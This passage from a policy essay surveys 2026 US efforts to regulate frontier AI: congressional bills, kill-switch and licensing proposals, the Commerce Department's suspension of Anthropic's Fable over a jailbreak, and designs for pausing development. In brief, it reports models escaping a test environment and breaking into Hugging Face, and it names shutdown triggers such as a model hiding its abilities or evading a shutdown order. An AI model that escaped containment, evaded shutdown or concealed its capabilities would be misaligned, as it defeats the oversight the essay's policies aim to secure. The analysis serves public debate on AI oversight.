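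The bill had not reached a vote a year later. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's safety bill or on two others. Hawley was also planning a bill to make AI companies liable for harm, so he still preferred lawsuits, as he had in 2023.

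### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would have made many of the state disclosure requirements federal law. It also covered computer security, worker training and advance notice of mass layoffs caused by AI. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

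That provision was politically difficult. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same wider framework. The bill's duties increase with a developer's revenue and spending on AI, which partly answers the objection about fixed costs. All frontier developers would have to report on their models, large ones would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would be continuously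 assessed by outsiders. The government would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, so a company could not comply just by keeping very modest promises.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. But the statement contains only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government would not examine the model before accepting it. The penalty for ignoring the duty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, while the duty covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.

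The bill would license auditors rather than developers. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the government at least every six months on whether the developer's measures were adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard close to the safety case that Marcus wanted in 2023.

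This arrangement still depends on tests that do not exist. The under secretary could license a verifier only after finding that its plan would ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe, and current methods cannot support that finding for a model that may have hidden aims. The developer would also choose and pay its own verifier, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The sponsors evidently saw this danger, since the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and requires an annual report from Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are still independent.

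A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Heron could therefore stay on the market after an inconclusive test under the FRONTIER Act, whereas a licensing system would keep it off.

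The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

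### Kill switches and the bill blocked in September

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran prepared for introduction in the House on the same day, is mostly about emergencies. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), covered companies would have to build the means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report incidents. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use those controls in response to, for example, a model concealing its abilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, or conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Violations could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

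The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A shutdown order could have helped in a case like that if the company noticed in time and still controlled the machines. But the triggers based on deaths and damage apply only after the harm has begun.

This bill is easy to confuse with the AI Emergency Button Act, a separate Senate bill. The Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance that act on 16 September (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

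The bill blocked on 29 September was a different one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, sponsored by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it after Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection therefore doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

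Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Early access would have given officials time to test a model, though requiring access is weaker than requiring approval.

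Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies nearing huge stock-market listings would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. The White House released a voluntary accord with technology executives the same day.

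| Federal proposal | How the government could stop a model | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban on release if the developer does not take part in testing | No timetable for a vote in mid-September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | No approval stage; attorneys general could ask a court for an order against violations | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
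| FRONTIER Act | Temporary order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order from the secretary of homeland security | Unveiled on 23 July 2026 |
| Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act | Enforceable standards, with access 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September 2026 |

Cruz was negotiating his own bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled too. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the next Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

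## Government approval of model releases in the United States in 2026

By 23 July 2026, when the FRONTIER Act reached the House, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. No statute gave the administration the power to license models. It used export-control law against Anthropic, but two weeks later it only made a request to OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic.

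### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic imposed the first restrictions itself. It gave access to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026). Defenders could fix such flaws, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited them.

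The White House began considering a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Donald Trump postponed an AI order in May. The milder version he signed on 2 June set a voluntary review of 30 days instead of 90, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

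Executive Order 14409 called for a classified hacking test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. According to the text in the Federal Register, this period would come before the developer shared the model with other "trusted partners", which it would select together with the government. A model could therefore go first to officials and then to partners such as electricity companies before ordinary customers could use it. Officials had 60 days to design the framework.

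The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing means only that the order gives officials no new power to require licenses. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

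On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying it would need an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

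The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did very little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's unpublished evidence.

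On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

It came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic said, agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier also flags more innocent coding requests, which then go to an older model. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

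- early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
- quick reports of significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these steps as a continuation of earlier cooperation. But in a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to conditions that included actively looking for security risks and addressing them. A licensing board might well have attached similar conditions. After the controls ended, Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic coordinated with the government on wider access.

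### OpenAI's limited preview

Before Fable returned, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

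OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. By OpenAI's own measure, the model had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to it as a long-term one, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

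CAISI then ran more tests, although the executive order does not mention CAISI, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

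OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

### The framework the public could not read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not disclose its contents. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies.

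The main account of the framework's contents is Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It does not cover open models. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

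During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. These rules partly close the gap in Salvador's scheme over internal use before approval. However, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a company could use a model internally for months before these rules applied.

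OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a review before its release in September. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### How this differs from a statutory licence

A licensing statute can be badly drafted. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline, for example, set no deadline and no grounds for refusal. The table compares practice in 2026 with what a carefully written statute could provide.

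| | Statutory licence | American practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A power that Congress has defined | Export-control law for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Standards that developers can read before they apply | A classified hacking threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Deadline | A date by which the regulator must decide | Up to 30 days for voluntary access; no published limit on the June restrictions |
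| Reasons given | A written decision that answers the evidence | A general security concern, with the evidence given to Anthropic orally |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court | No published procedure for companies; a customer sued over the June order |
| Equal treatment | One rule for models of similar ability | Case-by-case decisions, with open models outside the framework |

The legal basis was uncertain even for Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Applying them to Fable meant treating the model itself as a controlled technology and remote use of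 it as an export.

The department had for years taken a different view of remote use, advising in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software, without handing over the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The customer that sued, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, argued that the order went beyond what the law allowed. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an appeal when a restriction lasts only 19 days, because most of the damage is done before a judge can rule.

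In his letter, Lutnick cited possible misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia as the reason for the order, according to a Reuters report described in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). This did not tell Anthropic what to fix, so the company had to work that out from a spoken description of the jailbreak and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

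The evidence on whether the government treated AI companies equally is mixed. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 as well as Fable, which suggests that they were trying to treat models with similar abilities alike. But GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, even though Anthropic found that it could do everything described in the Amazon report. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government's choice of whom to consult drew a similar complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies not invited to the August meeting did not learn what the framework contained.

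### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to licensing without a law. Conner wrote that the government was in effect setting the standards for new models, choosing who got them early and deciding when the public could have them. On this view, OpenAI's consent meant little because the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. Conner worried most about favouritism, warning that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or hold up a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

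No law required OpenAI to ask for permission, as the White House said, but the decision does not seem to have rested entirely with the company. OpenAI had said publicly that it did not want a restricted launch, and it agreed to one two weeks after the government showed how quickly it could take a competitor's model off the market. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the August framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". For Anthropic, the June order was literally a licence requirement, although it formally covered only exports and access by foreigners. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of June and early July. The term is less certain for the Astra review, because Altman called that process "productive" and the public does not know whether officials would have tried to stop the release.

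There was a good case for acting quickly in June. Once someone finds a serious jailbreak in a public model, attackers may be able to use it within hours, and a regulator that had to hold a hearing first would act too late. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. The administration had not yet created its review framework, and Congress had passed no relevant law. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible. Fable returned within three weeks.

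This case supports an emergency order that takes effect immediately, but it gives much less support to keeping the rules private in August, when nobody had to decide overnight. The administration's defenders cited national security and continuing changes to the document, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that the government might have good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme worked. The government could publish the deadline, the officials responsible and the way to appeal without helping anyone cheat on the hacking test.

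In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent on 3 August, five senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but they wanted to know its criteria, legal authority, timelines and appeal process. They also thought this unpredictability was helping China. A Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable and Mythos, and customers who cannot rely on an American model have a reason to choose a foreign one. The share price is weak evidence of lasting damage, but the worry about reliability is reasonable, since Fable became unavailable within hours.

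Most of these critics accepted that the government should have some power over releases, and objected mainly to how officials had used it. Conner thought the action on Mythos might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

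### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed the voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made four safety commitments, none with a date.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the next stage. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

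The companies agreed to dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. By 31 December each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

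The accord is not binding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that companies face no clear penalty for missing a date, and that the accord does not define the "critical areas" in which the new controls should monitor models. The companies will communicate with the task force through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. By January, outsiders can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds.

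The executive order binds federal agencies but creates no rights that a company or a citizen could enforce in court. An export-control order binds the company that receives it while it is in effect. Lutnick withdrew the one against Anthropic without giving up the claim that the department may issue such orders, so a developer that treats the reviews as optional still risks receiving one. The state disclosure laws and the European rules also remain binding on the companies they cover.

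### The harms these reviews look for

The June order concerns hacking. Its classified test measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not cover biological dangers. Its other provisions deal mostly with protecting government networks, finding software flaws and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

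The scope widened later in the year. The August framework refers to national security risks in general, which could include biological weapons. The science advisers' study explicitly covers biosecurity, and the December commitments include plans for biological risks and controls to stop models from getting into systems they were not meant to enter. These are close to the two dangers Altman named to the Senate in 2023. Hacking is also partly a present harm, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

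Nothing known about the process addresses other present harms. Neither the order nor the reported terms of the framework and the accord provide for tests of discrimination, invented accusations or faked sexual images. The terms for Fable's return dealt with jailbreaks and security, and the published reason for holding back GPT-5.6 was its hacking ability.

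## Pausing development instead of licensing it

The government reviews of 2026 delayed releases by days or weeks, but the companies could keep building their next models. A pause on development stops that work. It is simpler than a licence in one respect, because nobody has to judge a particular model's test results if every large training run has to stop. But somebody still has to decide which work must stop, check that it has stopped, and decide when it may resume.

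### The letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatories, including Marcus, Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

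They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key companies, but did not say who would check or how. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, they wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard is much stricter than Marcus's weighing of benefits against harms, and no test for hidden aims could meet it even in late 2026.

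The signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on regulation, which should include at least:

- new regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power;
- watermarks and similar methods to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
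- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

Licensing is not on the list, although a regulator that tracked and certified capable systems would have most of what it needed to issue licences. Watermarks and liability would also have helped with present harms, but the pause itself would have done little about them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, so the chatbot that falsely accused a law professor could have stayed online. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of language models, whose authors publicly objected to the letter's emphasis on future risks.

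### Six months without a pause

No government imposed a moratorium, and no leading developer announced that it would pause because of the letter. OpenAI came closest, perhaps by coincidence, when Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had run. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI the same month, less than four months after the letter's date.

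The companies did a little of what the signatories wanted. In July, seven of them promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release, and four founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. These steps fell far short of audited protocols, but at least some cooperation on safety was possible without a pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and Amodei compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models would give researchers a great deal to study. The argument about 2023 is a good objection to a pause for laboratory research, but a weaker one to a pause for writing laws and hiring inspectors,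 which could have started that year without better models.

### Three ways to design a pause

A fixed-length pause, like the one in the letter, is the easiest kind to explain. It starts on an agreed date and can end when the time is up, even if no one has finished the safety work. A developer that expects to resume in six months can also spend that time preparing its next training run.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would keep working until a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose Calder, the invented company from the licensing example, finds that a half-trained Heron can give useful help to someone making a pathogen. Calder stops the relevant work and notifies the other developers, who stop related work of their own. They analyse the dangerous ability and take precautions, and each resumes only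 when it reaches an agreed level of safety. This process repeats every time a model fails.

If competitors stop too, Calder has less reason to hide the result, because reporting it does not simply hand the lead to the next company. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or accept the verdict of one auditor who tests all their models. In the fourth version, the law would require them to run the tests and to pause after a failure. This legal requirement resembles a licence but reverses the burden of proof, since a developer may continue until a test shows danger. Poor tests would therefore let dangerous work go on. Competitors who agree to stop developing products may also break antitrust law, a problem that licensing does not have.

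The strictest design is a ban with conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the full text of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right.

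| | Pause of fixed length | Pause after a failed test | Ban until conditions are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An agreed date | One model fails a test for dangerous abilities | A law or treaty |
| How others check | Publicly, by a method the letter leaves open | Shared test results, or a common auditor | Not specified in the statement |
| When work resumes | After at least six months | When developers reach agreed safety levels | When scientists broadly agree and the public supports it |
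| Main way it fails | Time runs out before the safety work is done | The test misses the danger, or a developer hides the result | Nobody can settle whether the conditions are met, or someone builds in secret |

A ban with conditions avoids a weakness of a fixed pause, which developers can simply wait out. But the statement is only one sentence long and doesn't specify who would declare that a scientific consensus exists. Public support is easier to measure. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reported a poll by the organisers in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That majority can still disappear once a ban makes people worse off, for example by delaying a medical treatment.

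### Rivals who do not stop

A company that pauses alone may only fall behind its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, because those tools did not exist.

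Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei preferred "pacing", or slowing the improvement of models without halting it. Pacing would involve common standards among companies in democratic countries, talks with China, and continued controls on chip exports. To check that companies kept their promises, outside evaluators would work inside each one with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

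Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, drew the opposite conclusion from the same competition. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

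Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expected the work to take many years. But Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even a one-year delay would use up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Those that distil American models might slow down without an agreement, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Amodei's figures therefore seem to support Lifland's argument for international coordination, although they don't show that China would agree or that anyone could verify an agreement.

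### Computing power that accumulates

A pause could end in a bigger and less predictable jump than the steady progress it replaced, because companies would keep receiving chips while training was stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run a company can carry out doubles in size every six months. After a one-year pause, the company could go straight to a run four times as large as its last one. Without the pause, it would first have trained a model at double the size, and people would have had six months to find out what was wrong with it.

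Governments could reduce this danger by letting work resume in steps, for instance by allowing no training run more than twice the size of the last one inspectors had examined. They could also limit the building of data centres during the pause. Companies would have less reason to buy chips while they could not use them for training, but they would still want many to serve customers, and could later switch those to training. If researchers may continue with small experiments, they will also have a year of better methods ready for the first large run.

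### What has to stop

The letter covers systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the organisers' answers to questions refer to models "larger" than GPT-4. The two probably seemed much the same in 2023, but a pause on larger models would not have stopped DeepSeek-V3.2, which surpassed GPT-4 with less computation. A pause on more powerful models would depend on developers' forecasts of how powerful a model will be.

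A higher threshold has the same problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These included models that advanced the frontier. A pause on runs above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would thus have allowed much of the year's progress at one of the leading companies.

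Stopping releases would miss even more. The same article describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

Lifland preferred to cap the computation a company uses for AI research and development. Such a cap can cover experiments as well as the final training run, and an inspector can apply it without deciding whether any model is dangerous. However, the inspector would have to distinguish research from serving customers, which runs on the same machines. The ban on superintelligence is even harder to apply because it specifies the forbidden result but not the steps that lead to it. To stop a developer in time, a government would have to set an earlier limit, and would then face the same choice between size, ability and total research.

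### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

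This was a voluntary pause by one company, which decided for itself when to resume. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. But Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. The delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic continued its other research, and with it most of the work towards better models. Lifland thought that the model slightly underestimated the delay. The estimate also covers only speed, and six weeks of better security could still prevent a theft, which would be worth much more than a three-day delay.

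Another promise in the same essay sounds smaller but may slow development more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggested that a law should initially set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

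Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if developers applied it throughout the period of rapid progress. The wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Both estimates are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

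Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, found the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared the industry to a car driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wanted it to stop rather than slow down.

Amodei's plan for legislation goes further than what Anthropic has done on its own. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, and even its training or internal use. The law would give the government a licensing board's most important power, the power to refuse, though companies would not necessarily have to wait for permission each time. Lifland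 supported this power but expected disputes over individual models.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The limits would change over time. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to having no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if somebody independent decides.

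The proposed yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's figures for it on 22 November. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token (with natural logarithms). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would promise not to go below a set level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. This resembles coordinated pausing, except that a company would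 stop at a certain level of general ability without waiting for a dangerous ability to appear.

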